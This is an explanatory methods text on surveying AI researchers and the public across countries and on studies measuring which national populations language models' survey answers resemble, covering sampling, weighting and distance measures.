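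The loss of generality is more serious. A survey of a million US respondents would measure the US gap almost perfectly but would not show whether the gap exists in Japan. It also couldn't show why the gap exists if the cause hardly varies within the United States. For example, AI researchers might value risk more only in countries where start-ups employ many of them, and testing this requires data from countries with different job markets.

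### Who counts as being from a country?

The team could define its US sample by residence, citizenship, birthplace or upbringing. The table shows how these filters treat four invented researchers.

| Researcher | Lives in the US | US citizen | Born in the US | Grew up in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in India, moved to California for a doctorate, works there on a visa | Yes | No | No | No |
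| Grew up in Ohio, now works in London | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Born in Seoul, moved to Texas at two and became a citizen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Born in Boston to visiting French academics, grew up and works in Lyon | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the question is whether researchers differ from the people they live among, it is natural to select both groups by country of residence. This is also easy to do, because most national surveys of the public already sample residents.

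Sampling by citizenship suits questions about democratic control, such as whether the people who build AI want the same laws as the country's voters. But it would exclude researchers on visas, who help build the technology and may be a large part of the profession.

Birthplace never changes and is easy to ask about, but it is a poor guide to culture for people who moved as young children. Upbringing is closer to what most researchers mean by culture, but they have to define it, for example as the country where someone spent most of the years between 6 and 16. Any definition will misclassify some people who moved in the middle of childhood.

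Whichever filter the team chooses, it should apply the same one to both groups. If it excludes non-citizen researchers but compares the rest with a survey of all US residents, it creates a new difference between the groups, because only the survey includes non-citizens.

### Migrants and the mix that remains

The researcher from India may not be culturally typical of India, or of America even after many years in California, because people who migrate aren't a random sample of the country they leave. They may be more educated, more ambitious or less attached to local customs than their compatriots, and employers and visa rules select further among them. The Japanese exchange students in the study by Heine and colleagues, for instance, were probably more independent than most people in Japan.

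Migrants' values can also change after they arrive, and the country they left keeps changing too. Someone who left South Korea in 1990 may remember customs that few young Koreans now follow.

Immigrants' values don't have to lie between those of their old and new countries. Suppose people rate the importance of religion at 8 out of 10 on average in one country and 6 in another. Those who move from the first to the second because they dislike living under religious rules might average 4, which is lower than either country's average.

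A sample of US residents therefore still mixes cultures, and the mix may differ between researchers and the public. In the worked example, suppose half of the US researchers grew up abroad, compared with 10 per cent of the US public. Suppose also that, in both groups, people who grew up abroad score two points lower than people who grew up in the US. The following averages would then produce the overall figures of 6 and 5.

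| | Grew up in the US | Grew up abroad | All US residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Public | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Researchers score 1.8 points higher than members of the public with similar backgrounds. The residents-only comparison shows a gap of just 1 point because more of the researchers grew up abroad.

The 1-point gap describes how the people building AI in the United States differ from those around them. The 1.8-point gap is a better starting point for asking whether people who enter the profession are unusual for their background. The team would do better to keep everyone in the sample, record where they grew up, and compare people with similar backgrounds. Keeping only people who grew up in the United States would leave 50 researchers and about 90 members of the public, and raise the standard error to 0.35.

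### US experts and the US public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, defined both the public and the experts by residence. Pew, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 from a panel that it recruits mainly by writing to randomly selected home addresses. Between August and October 2024, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

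No list of US-based AI experts exists, so Pew's researchers made one. They collected the names of people who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, including large machine learning conferences, business events and meetings on ethics and government policy. They removed people whose employer or email address placed them abroad, and checked professional profiles and personal websites when they were unsure. This left 8,377 people. They found email addresses for 7,933 of them and invited them all. The questionnaire asked whether respondents lived in the United States and worked on AI, and ended if they answered no to either.

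Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the experts were far more positive about AI than the public, including about its effect on jobs. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would regulate it too loosely. The survey measured attitudes to one technology, so it doesn't show whether the groups differ in basic values such as tradition or security.

Sampling one country means the gap can't be due to the experts and the public living in different countries, but it leaves other explanations open. About 13 per cent of the invited experts took part, and those enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to answer. Pew weighted the public sample to match US adults but left the experts unweighted, because nobody knows the composition of the profession. Male experts were more optimistic than female experts, so if men were more likely to respond, the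 experts' average would be too optimistic.

The surveys also differed slightly in language, since the public could answer in English or Spanish but experts could answer only in English. Pew warns that the 551 Asian respondents in its public survey were mostly English speakers and may not represent Asian adults overall. A researcher comparing experts who had moved from Asia with members of the public from similar backgrounds would therefore have a weak comparison group, even though both surveys covered the same country.

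### Anthropic's staff and the US public

In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues) compared Anthropic staff with US adults. The two groups differed most in how fast they expected AI to improve. Ninety-one per cent of staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults.

The two samples came from different kinds of survey, according to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Sacher and colleagues weighted their answers to match US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and income. An internal Anthropic poll collected unweighted answers from 1,334 employees in all departments. The team chose these employees because they build and use advanced AI every day, so their answers show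 what people closest to the technology expect.

The staff sample covered all departments, not only AI researchers. Anthropic also has offices outside the United States, so some of the staff who answered may live abroad. But this can't explain much of the gap between the 91 per cent of staff and the 39 per cent of the public who expect a Nobel-level discovery. Even if a fifth of the staff respondents lived abroad and all of them expected one, about 89 per cent of those in the United States would have to expect one too. Staff in the United States would match the public only if at least 85 per cent of the staff respondents lived abroad.

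Who chose to answer could matter more. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and roughly a quarter of that number answered the August survey. If only about 22 per cent of the employees who didn't answer expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the company as a whole would match the public. Such a large difference between those who answered and those who didn't is unlikely, but a smaller one could still make the true gap between the company and the public noticeably smaller than the survey's.

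The answer options also differed. The public could choose "don't know", and between 12 and 21 per cent did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these answers out. Staff had no such option, although they could skip a question. Counting every "don't know" as a no would lower the public's 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent, and counting every one as a yes would raise it to between 46 and 52 per cent. The gap with staff would still be at least 39 points.

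Occupation is a more plausible explanation for the groups' different expectations about their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. But US workers are more likely to have manual or service jobs, as IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. Mechanics and people in production and transport expected AI to take over the least of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expected it to take over more. Comparing Anthropic's engineers with engineers elsewhere in the United States would remove much of this difference. The rest could reflect the staff's larger budgets for AI tools and their access to unreleased models.

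Sacher and colleagues also compared how two answers were related within each group, which is less sensitive to how the groups use the scale. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. They concluded that the groups probably have similar theories of the job market and differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do.

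The study is good evidence that the staff who responded at one AI company expected much faster progress than US adults did. It can't show what AI researchers in general expect, let alone whether their values differ from those of US adults.

### Asking one country how AI should behave

AI companies also survey the public to help decide how their models should behave. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on each other's suggestions. The two organisations chose participants to resemble US adults in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support.

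Sampling one country suits this method because people can vote on a stranger's suggestion only if they can read it and understand it as intended. A suggestion about free speech, for example, is easier to discuss among people who live under the same laws. The result can support claims about rules that a varied group of Americans agrees on. But it can't show that Kenyans or Koreans would agree, and the model trained on those rules may still serve users in both countries.

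Large samples from one country can also reveal differences within it. For the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, an average of about 1,000 per state. Job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, and 64 per cent of Americans shared it. The state results are better evidence of agreement across the United States than a national average alone, which a few large states could dominate. But all the states have the same federal government and similar national media, so their agreement is weak evidence that job loss is also the main fear abroad.

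The US survey supports estimates of the whole US population's views. Anthropic's international interviews with volunteer Claude users don't support such estimates for any country, but they can reveal hopes and fears that a US questionnaire might not cover.

### Does adding countries make a sample global?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. The choice between filtering participants by birthplace and by residence matters, since they were born in 75 countries but lived in 38.

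PRISM included samples designed to match the census in the United States and the United Kingdom, so it can support comparisons between those two publics, within the limits of an online sample. It has too few people from most other countries to support similar comparisons. If its 1,500 participants were spread evenly, there would be only about 40 per country, and the two census-matched samples leave fewer for the rest. PRISM is more useful for studying how preferences vary between individuals than between countries, because researchers can link each person's ratings to their background and stated views.

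OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project with about 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and originally came from more than 50. OpenAI wanted its models' default behaviour to reflect the values of the wide range of people who use them.

Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

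An average of 80 per cent is compatible with large differences between countries. If participants in the United States agreed 90 per cent of the time and everyone else agreed 75 per cent of the time, the average would still be 80 per cent. It would be difficult to check for such differences country by country, because the other 18 countries averaged only about 37 participants each. With 37 people, an estimate of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even if they are a random sample.

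Participants had to be able to read English, although they could write explanations in their native language, so they were not a random sample. This requirement excludes few people in the United Kingdom but many in Chile or Japan, where those who read English well may be more educated and have more contact with other countries. Participants from different countries could therefore resemble each other more than the general populations of those countries do. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirement biased the sample, and that some disagreements may reflect cultural divides where no single default can satisfy everyone.

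The project can show that people from varied backgrounds objected to particular parts of the Model Spec, and OpenAI used these objections to propose changes. It can't support an estimate of how much the world's population agrees with the document. A sample from several countries covers a wider range of backgrounds than a US one, but it represents people in general only if its members represent their countries and those countries represent the world.

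### Matched groups in several countries

The team in the worked example can keep much of the clarity of a single-country study by repeating the comparison in several countries. Suppose it surveys 100 researchers and 100 members of the public in the United States, and the same numbers in Japan. The gap in each country has a standard error of 0.28, but the average of the two gaps has one of 0.20. This recovers the precision the team lost by restricting the sample, without mixing the countries.

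The team can also test whether the gap differs between the countries. This is harder because the difference between two gaps combines the random error in four groups, giving it a standard error of 0.40 points. If researchers are one point above the public in the United States and one point below it in Japan, the gaps differ by 2 points, or five standard errors, and the team would easily detect the reversal. But if the gaps were 1 point and 0.5 points, the team would probably miss the difference. It would need about 256 people in each of the four groups to make a half-point difference equal to two standard errors.

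Groups from the same country may still answer under different conditions. A team might send its English questionnaire to researchers everywhere, since they publish in English, but use a Japanese translation for the Japanese public. The two groups in Japan would then answer in different languages, a problem that a US study largely avoids. The team should offer researchers in Japan the Japanese version too.

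Finding enough experts may also be difficult. Pew started with 8,377 names to get about 1,000 US experts, and most countries have far fewer AI researchers. Even a large survey of two countries would provide little evidence about the rest of the world.

### Country fixed effects

With data from many countries, researchers often use a regression with country fixed effects:

answer = country's own level + *b* × researcher + error

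Here "researcher" is 1 for AI researchers and 0 for the public. Each country has its own level, so the estimate of *b* comes only from differences between researchers and the public in the same country. In the original example, *b* is 1, the correct gap. The method also removes the effect of anything that shifts both groups' answers in a country by the same amount, such as a translation with milder wording.

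Fixed effects can't replace a missing public sample. If the team samples Japanese researchers but not the Japanese public, Japan's fixed effect fits the researchers' average, and dropping those researchers wouldn't change the estimate of *b*.

A single value of *b* also hides differences between countries and doesn't weight them equally. In an ordinary regression, a country's weight is its sample size multiplied by the share of researchers and the share of non-researchers. If the United States has 100 researchers and 100 members of the public, while Japan has 10 and 190, the United States gets about five times as much weight as Japan.

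- United States: 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50
- Japan: 200 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5

If the gap is +1 in the United States and −1 in Japan, the estimate is (50 − 9.5)/59.5, or about 0.68. A reader could easily conclude that researchers score higher in general, although they score lower in Japan. The team should therefore add a term that combines country with profession, so that the gap can vary by country, and report each country's gap along with any average.

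### Saying whom the result applies to

Many teams can't afford surveys in several countries, but they can say how far their results apply. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper in psychology state which population its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why.

A method section already describes who took part. The proposed statement adds the broader population that the researchers believe the participants represent, and also covers materials, procedures and the historical period. For each, the researchers should say which features they think matter and whether they have direct evidence or are relying on theory. Simons and colleagues want readers to treat claims of generality that rest only on theory as not yet supported. They also suggest that researchers end the statement with a standard sentence saying that they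 know of no other characteristics the results depend on.

The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) asks authors in its guidelines to discuss what their participants' nationality and cultural context might mean for the findings if they want to generalise.

The team in the worked example could write that its result applies to adults living in the United States and to AI researchers who live there and publish at major conferences. It should add that half of those researchers grew up abroad, that everyone answered in English, and that it has no evidence about the gap in other countries. If the team expects the gap to exist in Canada because the job markets are similar, it should give that reason and call the claim a prediction.

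The statement should also include the date, since attitudes to AI can change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 US adults in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent in about a month, according to Park.

Simons and colleagues argue that these statements also make failed replications more informative. If the team claimed that AI researchers everywhere value risk more than the public, a Japanese study that found the opposite would contradict the claim. If the team limited its claim to the United States, the same result would instead show that the pattern does not extend to Japan. Authors may be reluctant to limit their claims when journals reward broad ones, so Simons and colleagues want editors to require the statement from everyone. With such a statement, readers would have known that nobody had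 checked whether the gap holds abroad, although the team still would not have known that it reverses there.

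## Which people do language models resemble?

Language models usually answer survey questions more like people in rich, Western countries than like people elsewhere. This finding only ranks countries by similarity, so even the closest country's answers may differ greatly from a model's. The ranking also depends on which questions, countries and measure of distance researchers choose.

### From US groups to the cultural map

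*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from Pew polls to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups in the United States. All 60 groups resembled the US public as a whole more than any of the models did.

Developers trained some of the nine models, called base models, only to predict internet text. They trained the others further with human feedback, in which people judge or write replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

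The differences between groups were small. OpenAI's base model davinci had an alignment score of 0.80 with people earning less than $30,000 a year and 0.78 with those earning at least $100,000. For text-davinci-003, which was trained with feedback, the scores were 0.69 and 0.71. Davinci was slightly closer to the lower earners and text-davinci-003 to the higher earners, but the larger change was the drop in both scores.

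In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. They gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

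*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared an OpenAI GPT model with 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables from the World Values Survey. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, more distant nations tended to be less similar to the model, with a correlation of −0.70. But on some dimensions the model was an outlier from every human population, so its closeness to the United States doesn't mean it answered like a typical American.

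Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. All five were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

These early studies tested models from only a few companies, most of them American, so they couldn't show whether a model built in another country would resemble that country's people.

### Do Chinese models resemble Chinese people?

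In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten US models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Claude, Gemini and GPT. One has 36 statements about six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and the team compared the models' answers with those of 517 people in China and 515 in the United States. The other has 19 World Values Survey items on whether actions such as divorce are justifiable, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had answered.

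To reduce the influence of response styles, Haslett and colleagues first rescaled each person's and each model's answers to have the same average and spread. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers follow the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

On both questionnaires, the Chinese and US models resembled Americans more than they resembled Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the US ones. On the moral questionnaire, the country where a model's company was based made no detectable difference. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models that they were Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

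No single question explained the result. Leaving out the one with the largest effect, on homosexuality, closed only about a tenth of the gap. Models and Americans both considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey items because the comparison somewhat favours Americans. Even the average answers of the Chinese participants were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. However, the models' answers leaned towards Americans much more strongly than this. On the World Values Survey items, five of the 20 models refused at least one question every time, so Haslett and colleagues had to leave them out of the main comparison.

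A study with two countries can show only which country's people the models resemble more. The models might have been even closer to Swedes, so the result is better evidence that they differ from Chinese people than that their values are specifically American.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three smaller models: Gemma from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Qwen from China. They asked each model to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models was best at reproducing the answers of people from its home country. Qwen's answers for Chinese people were the least accurate of any pairing of model and country, though this may be partly because Qwen was much smaller than the other two models.

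### Claude compared with 90 nations

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it evaluate and revise its own replies using a constitution, a set of written principles. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with 90 nations on 55 World Values Survey items, asking the model each question five times. Countries disagree strongly on these items, so the results don't describe Claude's answers to less divisive questions.

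Claude gave usable answers to 52 items. Pourdavood correlated these with each country's average answers and found the highest correlations for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last, at 0.29 and 0.28. With only 52 items, the order of the leading countries is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap considerably, but the difference between these countries and Libya is much clearer.

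The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet, with a correlation of 0.96. Pourdavood also rewrote the items as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son had just come out as gay. Adding that the writer lived in one of 12 countries barely changed the position that Claude's advice implied.

Claude's answers to 31 of 47 items were outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood describes such answers as positions that no human population holds.

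That description is misleading because it compares one respondent's answer with national averages. An average of 9.02 is possible only if at least half of the people in that country answer 9 or 10, so Claude's answer is probably common there. The problem is worse on questions with two options. When asked whether they would object to drug addicts as neighbours, people can answer only 1 or 2, and national averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.64. Every individual answer is therefore outside the range of national averages.

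Claude chose an end of the scale on many divisive questions and nearly always gave the same answer when asked again. To find out whether this makes it unlike any person, a researcher would need to count how many individuals gave answers as extreme as Claude's across all 47 items.

### Is it being Western or being rich that matters?

Western countries also tend to be rich, educated, industrialised and democratic, so a model could resemble WEIRD populations for several reasons. Atari and colleagues found that a country's similarity to the GPT model they tested correlated at 0.85 with its income per person, a stronger link than the one with its cultural distance from the United States.

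Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), tested the five characteristics separately. They gave 47 World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct and measured how far its answers were from those of people in 64 countries and territories. They then used five measures to predict this distance: whether a country is Western, its average years of schooling, its industrial performance, its income per person and its political rights.

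When the regression included all five predictors, only two clearly mattered. Higher income predicted a smaller distance (standardised coefficient −0.47), and so did being Western (−0.32), though the latter result was only just statistically significant. In a further analysis, the model answered as a person from each country and represented Russia and the major East Asian societies relatively well, although none of them is Western.

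Comparing only Western and East Asian countries could therefore understate the problem, because it leaves out the poorer countries that the model resembles least. The gap between Swedes and Bulgarians in the European Social Survey study fits this pattern.

Qi and colleagues tested only one model. They chose an old one because newer models such as GPT-4 tended to put almost all the probability on one answer. The 64 countries also aren't independent evidence. So the study is a good reason to examine wealth separately from Western culture, but it doesn't show that wealth matters more for current models.

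### What might cause the resemblance?

The most common explanation for why language models resemble Americans is their training text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of US ones, as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did. That could explain why Chinese models resemble Americans, but not why US models do.

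Qi and colleagues found no relationship between how many internet users a country has and how similar it is to the models, so the amount of text may not be all that matters. Similarity was higher in countries with more internet freedom, which may indicate how openly people can write online, but this explained only part of the effect of wealth and of being Western. Both measures are rough substitutes for the training data, which OpenAI hasn't published.

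Human feedback is another plausible cause. The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models in the US study resembled the workers OpenAI had described hiring, many of whom were young and had degrees. Almost none of those workers were 65 or older, and all the models represented that age group poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI may have used different workers for its commercial models.

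Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on which countries their model resembled. This is consistent with the US study, because feedback could move a model from the views of poorer Americans towards those of richer ones while the United States remains one of the countries it most resembles.

Written principles could have a similar effect. Pourdavood argues that an instruction to choose the "least discriminatory" reply has no natural stopping point, so a model that follows it consistently will reach the end of the scale. This is a reasonable explanation for Claude's extreme answers, but the survey prompt also told Claude to choose the option that best represented its view. A model may also choose extremes because it doesn't feel the ambivalence that moderates people's answers.

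Some principles in Claude's earlier constitution should also have worked against a Western bias. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) lists one that favours the reply least likely to offend "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort" and another that does the same for people from less rich or industrialised countries. These principles may have had little influence, or may have affected the politeness of Claude's replies more than its position on divorce.

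Anthropic has since replaced these rules. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the first constitution as short, rigid rules and the current one as favouring broad values and good judgment. Anthropic published the current version in 2026, after releasing both models Pourdavood tested, so newer Claude models may answer differently.

The language of the prompt is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can change it without retraining the model. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak these languages. So English prompts can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

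The other causes are harder to separate because they all act during training. The table shows what researchers can learn from different comparisons.

| What the researchers compare | What the comparison can isolate | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| One model with prompts in several languages | The effect of prompt language | Which part of training produced the remaining resemblance |
| One model before and after its later training | The effect of later training as a whole | Whether feedback or written principles caused the change |
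| Copies of one model trained with different principles | The effect of the principles | Whether the effect would be the same with other training text |
| Copies of one model trained with feedback from different countries | The effect of who gave the feedback | Whether the effect would be the same with other training text |
| Models trained on different text, with the same later training | The effect of the text | Which features of the text matter |
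| Models from companies in different countries | Very little | Text, feedback, principles and model size may all differ |

Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models, the least informative design. Pourdavood suggests testing models from other companies to see whether constitutional training explains why Claude's results are so extreme. If the other models were as extreme as Claude, the constitution would be a less likely cause. If Claude were more extreme, its training text or feedback could still be the reason. Training copies of one model with different constitutions would be a better test, but outside researchers can't do this with Claude because they don't have access to its base model.

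### Whose average counts as human?

A claim that a model is close to "humanity" depends on how researchers combine countries. Suppose the average answer to a question on a scale from 1 to 10 is 8 in a country of 10 million people and 3 in a country of 90 million. The combined average is 5.5 if both countries count equally, but 3.5 if they are weighted by population.

- average of the two countries: (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5
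- average of all the people: (10 × 8 + 90 × 3)/100 = 3.5

The choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

| | Distance from the average of countries | Distance from the average of people |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Model that answers 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers sometimes choose weights without meaning to. If they interview 1,200 people in both countries and pool the answers, the result is 5.5, because each country supplies half of the sample.

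For a purely descriptive question, the right weights follow from what the researcher wants to know. For example, a researcher who wants the average answer of all adults in the two countries weights each adult equally. But if a company uses the result to decide which values its model should express, the weights determine whose views count and by how much, and survey data can't settle what those weights should be.

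Giving every country equal weight treats each national culture as equally worth representing, and it prevents a few large countries from dominating the average. But in the example, each person in the small country counts nine times as much as each person in the large one. The result also depends on borders. If the large country split into three, each with an average of 3, the average of countries would fall from 5.5 to 4.25 without any change in people's views.

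Giving every person equal weight fits the democratic idea that nobody's views matter more because of where they live. But the views of small nations then almost disappear from the average, even on matters that affect them most. Equal weighting also requires data from the largest countries, and Pourdavood's dataset had no national averages for India, where more than a sixth of the world's people live.

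A company could instead weight people's views by how much they use its model, since users depend directly on its answers. But this leaves out people who are affected by the model without using it, such as job applicants whose applications it screens. Weighting by use could also perpetuate an existing bias, because people may avoid a model that serves them badly, and their views would then count for even less.

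One alternative to averaging is the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal, mentioned by Qi and colleagues, to look for values that people around the world already agree on. This would avoid imposing one culture's views on another, but it gives little guidance on divisive questions such as abortion. A model could also adapt to each user, which respects differences between people but risks stereotyping them or endorsing views that harm others.

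It is also unclear whether a model should resemble any population. Santurkar and colleagues intended their scores for examining models, not as a target, because a model that perfectly matched a group would reproduce its prejudices. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (2025), Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore measured both how closely five models' answers matched those of WEIRD countries and whether the models' answers conflicted with human rights principles.

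Pourdavood describes a similar disagreement about Claude. A universalist may welcome Claude giving people in Bangladesh and Sweden the same advice about equality, while a pluralist may object that the advice ignores the different circumstances people in each country face when acting on it. A pluralist can make this objection without endorsing harmful customs. For example, coming out to one's family may be much more dangerous in one country than in another, and good advice should take that into account even if the underlying values are the same.

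Researchers can at least report results for several weightings and name the populations they used. In an interview with IT Brief Australia, Atari advised people to "be allergic to the term human" when they compare AI systems with people.

### Why an average can match when nobody does

Even after researchers have chosen a population, a model can match its average without resembling any of its members. Suppose 500 people answer 1 and 400 answer 10. Their average is 5, so a model that always answers 5 matches it, even though every person's answer is at least four points from the model's.

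The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it compares whole distributions of answers. Here the distance is 4.4 points out of a possible 9, which gives an alignment score of only about 0.51.

Other distributional measures ignore the order of the answers. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always says "not at all". The Wasserstein distance reflects this, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of each answer separately, is the same for both models. So is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure that Durmus and colleagues used.

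A model can match the distribution of people's answers to every question and still combine answers in ways that people don't. Suppose half of a population is religious and opposes divorce, while the other half is not religious and accepts divorce. A model that picks each answer at random would match both distributions, since it would pick the religious answer half the time and the answer opposing divorce half the time. But half of its completed questionnaires would combine being religious with accepting divorce, or being nonreligious with opposing it, and nobody in the population gives either combination. Researchers have to compare the correlations between answers to detect this.

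*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested whether the choice of measure matters. The study gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared the models' answers with those of people in six countries. It used the squared distance between averages, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a new measure of how much the correlations between answers differ.

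The first two measures had a correlation of only 0.465 across all the comparisons. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral but 0.28 for Llama 3. The same change could improve a model on one measure and worsen it on the other. When Llama 3 gave varied answers instead of always choosing the most likely words, the squared distance from US averages fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but the divergence rose from 1.71 to 2.99.

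Matching the averages also didn't guarantee realistic correlations between answers. When Mistral gave reasons before each of its varied answers, its squared distance from US averages was only 0.022, similar to the distance between some Western countries. But its answers followed stricter patterns than people's do. The distance between its correlations and those of Americans was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

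Libovický treated each conversation with a model as one respondent, which makes it possible to calculate the correlations. But repeated conversations with one model aren't a sample of different people, so it isn't surprising that the model's answers are correlated differently from people's. The difference matters most when researchers want to use a model to simulate a population, and less when they only want to know which option it usually favours.

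### Closer to the majority, but less varied

Developers can train models to imitate survey respondents, and the choice of measure affects what the models learn. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They asked the models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as a married woman in Nigeria of a given age, education and social class, and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

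Training improved every model's alignment score by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the models also began to give nearly everyone the same answers. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between answers for people from different countries, on the same 100-point scale. Diversity was 37.9 for real people, while for the models it was between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Gemma fell to 0.5.

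For example, when asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 per cent of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat". After training, nearly all the models chose "do not trust very much" every time.

A model's score can improve while the diversity of its answers falls. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 40 per cent answer no, and a model gets a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time reproduces the population's distribution but matches only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always answers yes matches 60 per cent of the time, so it scores higher even though it never gives the minority's answer.

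Some loss of diversity is reasonable. Most variation in values is between people in the same country, and a model given only someone's country, age and education can't predict all of it, so its best guesses will vary less than real people's answers. But a diversity score near zero means that the model's answers hardly vary even between countries, which differ on many of these questions.

The six models were small, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of training, so other methods may preserve more variety. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik only on the five groups whose answers it had reproduced worst. It then reproduced all five groups' answers better, and its measured bias fell by 16.8 per cent. The groups it represented worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

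## Do a model's survey answers measure values?

Researchers who survey people assume that each respondent has a fairly stable attitude, which their answer reflects with some error. They also assume that differences between respondents show how opinion varies in the population. Neither assumption can safely be made about a language model. Its answer may depend mostly on how the researcher presents the question, and repeated answers from one model don't come from different respondents.

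### One model, many answers

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, show how little repetition adds. They gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with a choice between two reasonable actions, and put every scenario to most of the models 30 times. That makes 6,750 answers per model, but the models nearly always repeated their earlier choice. The number of independent answers these are worth is

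effective sample = total answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between repeated answers to the same question. For a typical model ρ was 0.985, so the effective sample is 6,750/(1 + 29 × 0.985), or about 228. The 30 repeats added almost nothing to asking each question once.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, makes its answers more varied, but this variation comes only from chance, not from differences between respondents.

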